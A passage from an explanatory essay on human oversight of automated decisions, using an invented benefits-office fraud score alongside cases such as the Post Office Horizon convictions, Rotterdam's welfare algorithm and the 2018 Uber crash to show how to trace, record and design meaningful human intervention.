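| 1,006 online participants | Preference for AI over a human on tasks that seem to need human qualities | −0.12 |
| The same study | Preference for AI over a human on tasks that don't | +0.08 |

The rows use different tests and scales, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable. The effect among the undergraduates was modest. Those who answered ten more of the 25 questions correctly scored, on average, half a point lower on a five-point scale running from "I would not use" the chatbot to handing in its text unchanged. Many of the undergraduates failed a check on whether they were reading the questions, but the result held when those students were excluded.

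Tully and colleagues found that people with lower scores were more likely to see AI as magical and feel awe at it, and that these feelings statistically accounted for their greater interest. But the less knowledgeable participants also considered AI less capable and feared its effects more. These findings complicate enchanted determinism, in which awe and confidence in the machine go together.

The last study is the most relevant to automated decisions. When tasks seemed to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour, people who knew less about AI had a stronger preference for it. When tasks needed only something like logic or calculation, people who knew more had the stronger preference. Adding up three numbers about a claim looks like calculation, so knowledgeable reviewers might accept the office's score more readily than others. A supplier who said that the model "senses dishonesty"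 would make the same sum seem to need human qualities.

The researchers measured what participants already knew and did not teach them about AI, so the findings do not prove that explaining AI to people makes them use it less. They nevertheless warn companies that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal, and suggest that marketers emphasise its magic. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) includes a discussion question about where marketers should draw the line between creating excitement and misleading consumers. A benefits office has even less excuse than a shop for presenting AI as magic, because its claimants cannot go elsewhere.

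Other research looks at whether people follow a system's advice. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which participants who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more likely to accept its advice. Those who credited it with feelings were, if anything, slightly less likely to. Belief in the system's competence therefore seems to matter more than belief in its inner life, but the study cannot show whether the belief or the trust came first. In experiments by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 participants, wrong answers from an AI assistant made people less accurate, and consulting the assistant made them more confident even when it misled them. Shaw and Nave did not vary how human the assistant seemed. The review concludes that researchers still need controlled and long-term studies to establish how much human-like framing itself changes what people do.

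### The Horizon convictions

British courts trusted a faulty computer system even though nobody called it magical. The Post Office kept its branches' accounts on Horizon, an accounting system that used no machine learning. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, were responsible for any shortfall. When Horizon showed one, the Post Office demanded the money and often prosecuted the sub-postmaster for theft, fraud or false accounting. Some of these shortfalls were software errors, and no money was missing in those cases.

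Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to prove that the computer had been working properly. According to GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*, the Post Office told the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, in 1995 that it would find it difficult to prosecute unless courts presumed computer evidence accurate. In 1997 the commission recommended abolishing the requirement. Since it was abolished, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence to the contrary. The Law Gazette reports that more than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the Post Office's Horizon system.

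The commission had reasoned that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering wrong data. But a false shortfall looks just like missing cash. A sub-postmaster could deny taking the money, but to show that the software had caused the shortfall, she needed fault records held by the Post Office and its supplier.

The barrister Paul Marshall points out in *UK government failings on computer evidence risk more miscarriages of justice* that the Post Office first had to prove Horizon reliable in 2019, in a civil case that a group of sub-postmasters brought. The Post Office failed, and the judge compared its position to claiming that the Earth is flat. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of the convictions.

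Government officials blamed the wrongful convictions mainly on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, rather than on the presumption, in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, which announced a call for evidence in January 2025. They noted that no rule about computers can stop a party from misleading a court. They also warned that without the presumption, prosecutors might have to prove that every device worked, which would slow cases that depend on ordinary text messages.

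The concern about text messages is reasonable, but a narrower rule for records that software calculates could address that concern. The argument about disclosure is weaker. Like the default action in the benefits office, the presumption determines what happens when nobody proves anything. Under the present rule, a prosecutor who withholds the fault records can win. If the prosecutor had to prove that the system was reliable, withholding them would risk losing the case, although a prosecutor willing to give false evidence could still cheat.

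The presumption was still in force on 10 March 2026, when the House of Lords debated a change to the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Kidron called the change a "quick fix" and asked how defendants could challenge a computer's record without proper access to the system that produced it. Lord Beamish told the House that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program that he said was also faulty. In one Capture case, the convicted person has died and her elderly husband is waiting for the outcome. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* also mentions a cover-up of a fault in the court service's own IT that caused evidence to disappear or seem to disappear.

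### When mystery is an accurate description

A developer who says "we don't know why the model produced this" may be telling the truth. Experts lack a full theory of why deep learning works, and they often cannot trace a large network's individual outputs to reasons a person would recognise. Admitting this is better than inventing a reason, and Campolo and Crawford themselves worry that explanations given afterwards may turn out to be myths.

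Some behaviour of these systems is strange enough to be called mysterious. In one well-known demonstration, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that no person could see the difference, and an image classifier then identified it as a gibbon with high confidence. An engineer who thinks of the classifier as routine statistics might never test for such a failure.

Saying "it's just statistics" can mislead in other ways. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and its predictions changed when the researchers altered that representation. Few people who had heard that the network "just predicts the next move" would have expected this. The experiment shows that a description of a model's training can be a poor guide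 to what the model contains, though it doesn't show that the network understands Othello as a player does.

Describing software in human terms also has legitimate uses. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that the easiest way to predict a chess program's moves is often to treat it as if it "wants" to protect its queen, which doesn't require believing that it has desires. Freire and colleagues accept such shorthand if the speaker makes clear what it stands for. They also report objections to calling a language model a "library", because a library does not recombine its books into new text.

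In the benefits office, calling the result "just a statistical score" could hide as much as calling it "magic" does. A claimant who hears the phrase may picture a neutral measurement and never learn that managers chose the 0.70 and the 48 hours. Russell was talking about a scientific puzzle, why networks learn so readily from images and speech. That ignorance doesn't extend to which old files the office used, how many honest people it flagged last month, or who can release a payment. People in or around the office can find those things out, even if little is known about the theory of deep learning.

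## Tracing a decision back to the human choices in the software

A claimant whose payment has stopped can find out whose choices led to it without knowing any theory of deep learning. She, or more likely an adviser or auditor with access to the system, starts from what happened to her and works backwards:

1. Write down the effect on the person, with its date.
2. Find the instruction in the software that produced the effect.
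3. Find each condition that had to be true before the computer carried out that instruction, and each setting or score the condition uses.
4. Follow every one of those values to its source, which may be a manager's setting, a learned model or another organisation's data, until the trail reaches something a person did or decided.

At each step, the person tracing the decision asks who set the value, when and why. She also asks who can change it now, whether a change would affect one case or all of them, and what record exists.

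In the invented benefits office, the claimant's score rose from 0.69 to 0.83 after a clerk corrected a misspelt street name. The last line of the office's code stopped her payment because her score was above 0.70 and no reviewer acted within 48 hours. The score came from three inputs and four fitted numbers. Two of the inputs, one late document and one employer, match her file. The third, a count of three address changes, is wrong because the records program treats a correction as a move. The fitted numbers came from the office's old files, in which investigators had decided which claims to call fraud.

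By the end, the tracer might have a list like this:

| Candidate point | Who set it, and why | Who can change it now | Cases affected | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "fraud" in the old files | Investigators, who used one code for lies and honest mistakes | Managers, by having staff recode the files and the developer refit the model | All | A code on each file, no reasons |
| Choice of old files | The developer, who took the years already on computer | The developer, by refitting | All | A line in the developer's notes |
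| Choice of three inputs | The developer and the fraud manager, because the office already held the data | The same two people, by refitting | All | Minutes of a meeting |
| Fitted numbers, such as 1.9 | Nobody directly | The developer, by refitting | All | The model file |
| Count of address changes | A programmer in the records department, decades ago | That department, or a clerk who corrects one person's entry | All, or one | Each entry's edit history |
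| Threshold of 0.70 | The fraud manager, to give two reviewers a manageable 400 claims | The fraud manager | All | A memo |
| Clearing a flag | The reviewer, case by case | The reviewer, within 48 hours | One | Only if the reviewer acts |
| 48-hour default | Senior managers, to stop fraud quickly | Senior managers | All | None |

At six of the eight points, nobody can help this claimant without also changing how everyone else is treated. To get her money this week, she needs the records clerk or a reviewer.

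Rerunning the calculation with one value changed shows which choices affected her result. With the right number of moves, she scores 0.69 and keeps her payment. Raising the threshold to 0.80 would have spared some other claimants but not her. A reviewer who cleared the flag would also have saved her payment, so the records program was not the only cause. There are usually several choices that, made differently, could each have prevented the harm, and tracing them doesn't establish how to divide the blame. Courts sometimes have to settle which step was legally the decision, but a tracer can leave that open.

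The points are only candidates because the people in the third column may not be able to act in practice. The fraud manager, for instance, has the authority to move the threshold but may have no figures to base a new one on.

### Keeping a record that someone can follow

This payment was easy to trace because the example supplied all the facts. In a real office, the tracer would need a record connecting the score to the records program, which belong to different departments. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, proposed keeping such records for automated decisions in general. Scientists already record where their data came from and how they processed it, so that others can repeat the work. Decision provenance applies this practice to accountability. It covers the data, software versions, settings and human acts that led to a decision, as well as the decision's consequences.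 If the benefits office stops a payment by mistake and tells the housing office, whoever later corrects the mistake needs to know that the housing office has the wrong information too.

Singh and colleagues describe two ways of capturing this information. With "disclosed" provenance, programmers write into each program what it should record. The records are compact, but they contain only what the programmers anticipated, and the benefits office's developer might never have thought to log how another department counts moves. "Observed" provenance is collected by the software that programs run on, such as the operating system, which can record every flow of data between programs whether or not their developers planned for it. That would catch the transfer from the records program, along with a huge volume of irrelevant traffic. Neither method can capture why a manager chose 0.70, so someone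 has to write that down.

Singh and colleagues also see a problem of trust. An organisation that keeps good records may be producing evidence against itself, and when data crosses several organisations, each controls part of the record. Good records can also clear an organisation of blame, which gives some of them a reason to cooperate. Singh and colleagues suggest common standards and tamper-resistant logs, but they present decision provenance as a direction for research and do not test a working system.

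Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, extend the record beyond the flow of data. Their framework divides a system's life into four stages and twelve steps:

| Stage | Steps to record |
|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences |
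| Investigation | Audit, disclosure |

The idea comes from English administrative law, in which courts generally ask whether an official reached a decision properly, not whether the decision was right. An official must, for example, consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A court can often check this without understanding a model's calculations, by looking at which inputs the developer chose and what data went in. A corrected spelling, for instance, is plainly irrelevant to fraud.

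Besides secrecy and difficulty, Cobbe and colleagues identify another cause of opacity, which is that staff may not think to record the organisational side of a system, such as why they chose a supplier or rejected an alternative. They warn that incomplete records can direct suspicion to the wrong place. But recording everything gives the reader too much to work through and creates a new store of sensitive information about the people concerned. They therefore want records to be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to whoever will call the organisation to account. At the point of use, the records must also show what staff and software actually did, because daily practice tends to drift away from the manual.

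The framework leaves the exact contents of a log to each organisation. For the claimant's stopped payment, a usable entry might contain this:

```
claim 4471    scored 3 March, 09:14
inputs        address_changes = 3   (records program, version 2.6)
              late_documents  = 1   (claims desk, clerk 12)
              employers       = 1   (tax records)
model         version 4, fitted 12 January
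score         0.83
threshold     0.70   (fraud manager, 8 January, see memo 17)
screen        "Fraud risk: high"; inputs not shown
reviewer      file not opened
outcome       payment stopped 5 March, 09:14, by default
passed to     housing office, 5 March
```

The entry keeps the inputs as they were on 3 March because a clerk may correct them later, and the office could then no longer reproduce the score. The model's version number matters for the same reason. The line about the reviewer shows whether anyone opened the file. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021), which restates the idea of decision provenance, also includes system settings and the state of the workflow among the things to capture.

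The log shows that the number 3 came from the records program, but it still doesn't contain the mistake, so the tracer must ask the department that runs the program for the claimant's edit history. If the department deletes its histories after a month, the tracer can't find the source of an older mistake.

### Rotterdam's fraud score

Journalists produced the most thorough public trace of a welfare system. Rotterdam pays benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021, it used a machine-learning model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture to help choose whom to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years obtaining the system and published the results with the magazine *WIRED* and other partners.

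According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), the journalists sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code. It also supplied the list of inputs, its own performance evaluations and its data scientists' handbook, and handed over the working model when it faced possible court action. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts instead, but the file behind the charts turned out to contain the data, without names. The city never released the labels showing which people in the data investigators had found in breach of the rules.

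Rotterdam ranked benefit recipients by score and each year selected about 1,000 people from the top tenth of the list for investigation. Investigations ranged from a check of bank statements to a home visit in which investigators went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Some people lost their benefits. Because the cut-off depended on rank, it would have put a tenth of recipients under suspicion even if all of them had obeyed the rules.

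The model calculated the score by passing 315 inputs through 500 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions. Each new tree corrected for the errors of the trees before it. Men and women could go down different branches and face different questions, so being male might raise one person's score and lower another's. The model therefore had no single number for gender that the journalists could look up, as they could have in the benefits office. Instead, they made two copies of the training data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and ran both through the model. People were 1.25 times as likely to land in the high-risk group when they were set to female. The same method showed that they were 2.2 times as likely to land there with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. When the journalists changed several characteristics together, a migrant mother was more than five times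 as likely to be in the group as a single Dutch man.

Some of the inputs came from caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports that 54 were subjective assessments, and one was a box for general comments. The software turned any comment into a 1 and an empty box into a 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as its opposite. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes affected a fraud score. Another input was a code for the recipient's language. Half the people in the data had the code 0, and the city's director of income said the city did not know what that code meant.

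The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, some chosen at random and others after tips or checks on particular groups. About half had broken a rule, compared with about 21 per cent in a random sample of recipients. Only 52 were under 27, although a representative set would have had about 880, but age influenced the score more than any other input. The label "fraud" covered both deliberate cheating and honest mistakes. Rotterdam said many breaches occurred because recipients had to report small changes in their circumstances immediately, through a process many of them did not understand.

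The code also contained a test of whether the model flagged some groups too often. Anyone who read only the code would have assumed that the city used this test, but officials confirmed that they never had. They had run other, similar tests, found that some groups were over-represented, and changed the inputs four times before suspending the system. This illustrates why Cobbe and colleagues want records of what people did as well as what the system was built to do.

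Without the labels, the journalists could not tell whether the groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often. Their results therefore show that the model treated some groups as more suspect, but not that its error rates differed between groups. They also tested only the last version of the model, on data that did not represent the city's recipients. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance figures, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is harsher than the city's own finding that it was 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. If "accurate" there means the share of investigated people found in breach, the model would have raised that share from 21 in 100 to about 32, and most of the people investigated would still have done nothing wrong.

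This trace required a newsroom, the threat of a lawsuit and a leak the city had not intended. A recipient could not have started one. Outside auditors examined the system in 2021 and found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to another story on the Pulitzer Center site.

### Where the rules run out

Rotterdam's caseworkers changed people's scores whenever they typed a comment. In *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) argue that automation moves human discretion to "locations of uncertainty" rather than removing it. These are the points where a rule cannot produce a result until somebody makes a judgement.

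They take the idea from the sociologist Michel Crozier, whose book *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964) describes a French state-owned industrial monopoly. Rules governed almost everything in its factories except the breakdown of machines. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, and they could decide how and when to do it, which gave them a power that the organisation chart did not.

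Pääkkönen and colleagues find the same pattern in three studies by other researchers. In one, Angèle Christin observed American criminal courts that used software to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Judges had no legal precedent for how much weight to give these predictions, and they had the standing to decide for themselves. Some ignored the scores or openly criticised them. Discretion stayed with the people who interpreted the software's output at the end of the process.

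In Los Angeles, Virginia Eubanks studied a system that ranked homeless people by need and matched them with available housing. The ranking and matching were automatic, which left people little to interpret at that stage. The power to interpret had moved to data entry, where few people would look for it. The scores depended on a survey, and staff at different agencies disagreed about how to record people's answers, so they could judge the same applicant differently, partly by his attitude.

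The third study, by Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, is about platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Software matches workers to tasks and checks their results against fixed criteria. It can reject good work that differs trivially from the expected answer, and in practice workers cannot override it. Workers share advice through private channels about which answers the software will accept and which clients are reliable.

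The courts and the housing system support the argument well. The platforms fit it less well, because workers there have mostly gained unpaid work rather than power. Pääkkönen and colleagues recognise this burden, but they use "discretion" both for a judge who disregards a score and for a worker who guesses what a program wants. Rotterdam is a further complication because its caseworkers affected the scores without knowing it, and so influenced the outcome without controlling it. The three studies are illustrations, so they cannot show how often discretion collects in this way.

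The argument is still valuable as advice on where to look. Suppose the benefits claimant sent her document on time but forgot to sign it, and the clerk at the claims desk had to decide whether to enter it as late. The office's rules don't cover unsigned documents. If the clerk enters it as late, the claimant scores 0.83. If not, she scores 0.43, even with the wrong number of moves. The table of eight points omits this judgement because the code contains only the finished count.

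Pääkkönen and colleagues suggest recording who enters each piece of data, and perhaps giving that information to the algorithm as another input, though they describe both ideas as untested. The record would let the office discover that one clerk marks three times as many documents late as another. Using the clerk's identity in the score is a worse idea, because a claimant's chance of losing her payment could then openly depend on which clerk was at the desk.

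### Does a design choice control a single attack?

Lawyers and diplomats face a similar problem with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human command. Many demand "meaningful human control" but disagree about what it requires. In a three-article series for *International Law Studies*, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco looks for this control across a weapon's whole life. She summarises the argument in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*.

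According to Trabucco, three groups of people build their judgement into a weapon's behaviour. Developers choose the training data, the type of model and the design of the screen. If their data are unrepresentative, the weapon may systematically misidentify targets. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, and can confine it to a certain area, period or kind of target. Operators guide and watch it, and break off an attack that is going wrong. Trabucco thinks that in some ways operators have the least control, although the public tends to see them as the main safeguard. The weapon may act too quickly for them to follow, or wait so long that their attention fades.

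The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. In its report, which Trabucco quotes in an article for the Modern War Institute, the group asked that the people responsible for an attack have adequate information about the target and the likely effects, that a human operator start each attack with a "positive action", and that the people responsible be accountable for the outcome.

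Trabucco objects to all three conditions. She argues that the law of armed conflict already requires the information, and that accountability doesn't affect how the weapon behaves because it comes after the attack. She accepts that a positive act would count as meaningful control, but says it would sacrifice the speed that makes an autonomous weapon useful. That loss can be serious, since a defence against an incoming missile may leave no time for approval. But it gives no reason to think that an earlier choice provides the same control with less delay.

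Trabucco imagines a drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle that will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. Its operator receives a request to approve a strike and is still thinking when the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco rightly argues that people should look beyond the operator to the developers and the planner who authorised such strikes. Somebody had set the drone to strike if the operator didn't respond, and that choice did more to cause the deaths than the operator's hesitation. Article 36's rule would have prevented the strike because it requires a person to take a positive action before the drone can fire.

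The person who set that default determined the result of the attack but did not control it as an individual decision. To control an individual decision, a person must know something about the case and be able to change its outcome without changing the outcome of every other case. A developer working years earlier can do neither. Commanders have some of this control, and they have more of it when they define the mission more narrowly. A commander who releases a weapon for ten minutes against the only ship in an empty stretch of sea has in effect decided on a particular attack, while one who releases it over a city for a month has set a policy.

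A positive act isn't enough either. Pressing "approve" with three seconds left is a positive act, but the operator may have done it because the screen showed a 95 per cent chance that the target was an enemy instead of a 5 per cent chance that it wasn't. Trabucco points out that the two displays could lead the same person to different decisions. Article 36 asks for information as well as action, and the information is still necessary even though the law already requires it.

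Trabucco does not claim that the judgements at all three stages add up to meaningful control, and the benefits office shows why that caution is justified. Its managers chose the threshold and the default, and they are answerable for how those choices affect 400 claimants a month. Several people's choices stopped the payment on claim 4471, but none of them decided that it should stop. The managers had never heard of the claim, and the reviewers, who could have cleared it, did not open the file.

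## What makes a step in the software open to intervention

Either reviewer could have cleared claim 4471, but neither could tell from the screen that its address count was wrong. To intervene well at a step like this, a person needs a way to spot such errors as well as a button to clear the claim.

### Four conditions for the person

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person can reduce risk effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

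The person needs causal power, meaning their actions can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores their objections gives them only a "pseudo-option". They also need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each available action would achieve. The third requirement is self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out. Someone who hasn't slept, or whose job is too dull to hold anyone's attention, may lack it. Finally, they need fitting intentions. A racist who oversees university admissions could have the other three and use them to do harm.

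The reviewers of claim 4471 had causal power but poor epistemic access. Whether they had the other two conditions depends on how the office treats its staff. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. If the benefits office requires a written reason only when a reviewer clears a flag, it rewards her for leaving the flag alone. Requiring a reason in both cases would remove that reward. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, adds that more satisfying work could make suitable intentions more likely, although no screen design can stop a reviewer who means harm.

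Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible. An office that denies its reviewers the information they need therefore can't fairly blame them for missing a mistake, although legal responsibility may follow other rules.

The definition doesn't specify how much power or knowledge is "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues leave this open deliberately, because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different kinds of control. The conditions therefore give a designer a good list of questions, but no threshold for how much power or knowledge is enough.

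### From noticing to acting

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, then monitor the effects. In one of their examples, a radiologist checks a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans. She notices a false alarm, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override the program and changes the report.

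Monitoring can fail because the information is missing, the person doesn't notice it, or she misreads it. The benefits office's screen fails in the first way because it leaves out the inputs. If the office added them in small print under a red "high", reviewers might not notice them. A reviewer who did notice "address changes: 3" might still think the claimant had moved three times. Even a reviewer who understands the information needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an action that is available and not too burdensome at that moment.

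The person who notices a problem may not be the one who can fix it. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers or managers look at many cases and change the system. They add a compliance layer for enforcing regulations and contracts. A benefits reviewer can clear claim 4471, but only the records department can stop its program from counting corrections as moves. If she has no way to report the fault to that department, she will have to catch the same mistake in later claims.

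Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in for the hiring case showed that two people shared responsibility and that each might leave a problem to the other. The benefits office also has two reviewers and may have the same problem unless its software assigns each claim to one of them. The trials showed that the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but did not measure whether the resulting oversight catches more errors.

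### Waiting for approval and waiting for an objection

The benefits office could program its reviewers' step in two ways:

```
# Version A: the payment stops only if a reviewer confirms
when system flags claim:
    claim.status = "waiting"
    notify(assigned_reviewer, claim)

when reviewer answers:
    if claim.status == "waiting":
        if answer == "confirm":
            stop_payment(claim)
        claim.status = "closed"

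# Version B: the payment stops unless a reviewer objects
when system flags claim:
    claim.status = "pending"
    notify(assigned_reviewer, claim)

when reviewer clears claim:
    claim.status = "cleared"

when 48 hours have passed:
    if claim.status == "pending":
        stop_payment(claim)
```

In version B, the office's present rule, reviewers are on the loop, and the clock triggers the instruction to stop the payment. Version A would put them in the loop, and the instruction would run only after a reviewer answered.

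The second-to-last line of version B is easy to get wrong. The program must look up the claim's status when the 48 hours end. If it uses a copy saved when it raised the flag, the status will always be "pending", and the reviewer's button will have no effect even though her screen says "cleared". That would be a pseudo-option of the kind Sterz and colleagues describe. A tester could find the error by clearing a trial claim and waiting 48 hours.

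GitHub, a platform on which programmers store and release software, can hold a release until a person approves it or a set time passes. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a team can name up to six required reviewers, one of whom must approve the release. The team can also bar people from approving releases they started themselves. A separate wait timer can delay a release for up to 30 days but doesn't require approval. Administrators can bypass these protections unless the team has disabled that option, so a manager who sees "approval required" on a diagram should also ask who can bypass it.

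Version A still needs a rule for claims that nobody answers. On GitHub, a release that waits 30 days without approval fails automatically, according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*. This usually leaves the old software running, which is often harmless. Version A is also safe for someone who already receives a benefit, because she keeps getting it. But if a step waits for approval before the first payment, a new applicant gets no money during the wait. The designer has to consider how the wait affects the person as well as the program.

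The EDPS (2026) advises in a checklist that oversight should be more formal and fail-safe when a decision puts people's rights at high risk. This advice favours version A for decisions to stop a household's only income.

### Six levels of intervention

Both versions let the reviewer answer only yes or no. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a wider range of actions and arranges them in six levels by the mental effort they take, especially how much a person has to plan and predict.

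His main example is a car that parks itself. At level 1, the driver sees a group of small children coming and pauses the car until they have passed. At level 2, she sees that the car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, so she takes the wheel and parks it herself. At level 3, she leaves the car in charge but tells it to change direction further from the tree this time. This is level 3 because she has altered a setting rather than a movement.

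His example of a factory pump makes the higher levels easier to see. An AI system detects fluctuating pressure and warns that the pump needs replacing. The operator can reject the warning (level 1) or raise the amount of fluctuation the system tolerates (level 3). At level 4, she might experiment by keeping a spare pump ready and watching whether the old one keeps working, or by checking whether the system would still have caught past failures with the higher setting.

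At level 5, a person changes how the system will act for some time, for example by reducing a garden's automatic watering for several days. This takes more foresight because the results come later. Level 6 involves several connected processes. For example, a householder who postpones running several high-energy appliances until the sun is back has to think about how each delay affects the others.

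The benefits office could offer an action at every level:

| Level | What the person does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets an output aside for now | A reviewer holds a flag until an employer replies |
| 2 | Replaces the output in this case | A reviewer clears the flag |
| 3 | Changes data or a setting for this case | A reviewer corrects three address changes to two, and the score falls from 0.83 to 0.69 |
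| 4 | Makes a change to see its effect | A reviewer rescores the claim without the late document and gets 0.43 |
| 5 | Changes a rule for some future cases | During a postal strike, a manager has the system ignore late documents for two weeks |
| 6 | Changes several connected processes | A manager suspends stopped payments for everyone with a corrected address, and asks the housing office to wait as well |

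For claim 4471, level 3 is better than level 2. Clearing the flag saves this month's payment but leaves the wrong number in the file, where it may raise another flag next month.

Giving two pumps different thresholds, as level 3 allows, wrongs nobody, but two claimants with the same score can expect the same treatment. A reviewer who could raise the threshold for a single claimant could favour that person. The office should let reviewers correct facts in a case, but only a manager should be able to change the threshold, and the change should apply to everyone.

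Interventions in Herrmann's sense are temporary. He compares them with turning the knob on an office coffee machine to get one stronger cup, with the usual setting restored for the next person. A lasting change is a reconfiguration. Many similar interventions are a sign that the software needs to be reconfigured, so he wants staff to record what they changed and why. If reviewers correct the address count 30 times in a month, someone should repair the records program.

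This is also why Herrmann considers a stop button insufficient. Some lorries have an assistant that brakes to prevent rear-end collisions. It can brake unnecessarily when cars join a motorway close in front, so some drivers switch it off and occasionally forget to switch it back on. He proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time, after which it resumes and signals that it is on again. A full stop can also have such serious drawbacks that people avoid it and let a bad process run. In the benefits office, switching off the model would save claim 4471 but also let 80 fraudulent claims through each month, which is why few reviewers would ask for it.

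Herrmann derived the six levels from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions, but he has not tested them and knows of no interface that offers them all. There is no evidence yet that reviewers would use six levels well, and offering them all could crowd the screen and make the right action harder to find.

### Enough time to act

A person can have the right button and the right information and still be too late. An intervention can prevent harm only if:

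```
time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act
    < time until the effect becomes irreversible
```

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) makes the same point about evidence, which cannot help a person prevent harm if it arrives after an irreversible action.

In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. An employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the timing from the official investigation. The software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but its makers had not programmed it to recognise someone crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. It spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying the pedestrian, for instance as a vehicle or a bicycle. It warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person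 takes to react. The employee, who had been looking down, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

A warning at first detection would have come 28 times as long before impact. It is uncertain whether this would have saved the pedestrian, and drivers might have learned to ignore alarms if the car had sounded one for every object it couldn't classify. But the actual warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, which gave the driver only enough time to notice it.

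The benefits office's 48-hour window is longer, but it can still close before a reviewer has a chance to open the file. If the reviewers work Monday to Friday and the system flags a claim at five o'clock on Friday afternoon, the payment stops at five on Sunday. Counting two working days instead of 48 hours would fix this.

The deadline in the code may also differ from the one that matters to the claimant, because the office can restart a payment but can't undo an eviction. If her rent is due a week after the payment stops, a reviewer who acts on the third day can still prevent the worst of the harm, provided the money reaches her in time. A designer can therefore meet the time condition by giving reviewers better information, so they need less time, or by delaying the irreversible effect, for instance by continuing to pay part of the benefit during the review.

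### Enough reviewers for the flags

Each claim may meet the time condition on its own even though the whole caseload does not. The two reviewers have 280 hours a month between them, or 42 minutes for each of the 400 flags. If the fraud manager lowered the threshold to catch the 20 fraudulent claims the system misses, and the system then flagged 2,800 claims, the reviewers would have only 6 minutes for each.

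| | Threshold at 0.70 | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a month | 400 | 2,800 |
| Fraudulent claims among them | 80 | At most 100 |
| Honest claims among them | 320 | At least 2,700 |
| Minutes for each flag | 42 | 6 |
| Reviewers needed for 42 minutes each | 2 | 14 |

A reviewer can read the form in six minutes, but in that time she probably can't ask the records department for the edit history that would reveal the mistake in claim 4471. If reviewers spend 42 minutes on each file, they will finish 400 files each month and leave 2,400 unopened. Under version B, the office then stops all 2,400 payments, including at least 2,300 to honest people. Under version A, those payments continue, but the backlog of unanswered flags grows by 2,400 a month.

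The manager has weakened the reviewers' intervention point by using her own, even though she left their authority, their screen and the 48 hours unchanged. The law firm DLA Piper, writing about the EDPS checklist, describes the same gap between documents that promise a person "in the loop" and workflows that give that person little time.

An office can avoid this by setting the threshold and the staffing together, so that the number of flags does not exceed the reviewers' available minutes divided by the minutes a proper check takes. With 16,800 minutes a month and a 30-minute check, the limit is 560 flags a month. The calculation uses averages, so a difficult week can still overwhelm the staff. Reviewers with enough time can also still judge wrongly.

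### How much the person contributes to the calculation

Chiodo and colleagues classify arrangements by what the person adds to the computation. They borrow the oracle machine from the theory of computing, a program that can pause at certain points, query an outside source and continue with the answer. In their account, the source is a person. The program fixes all the paths the process could take, and the person's answers select one of them.

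Some questions make no difference. Chiodo and colleagues call a question real only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. Stopping the process doesn't count as an output. This gives them three classes:

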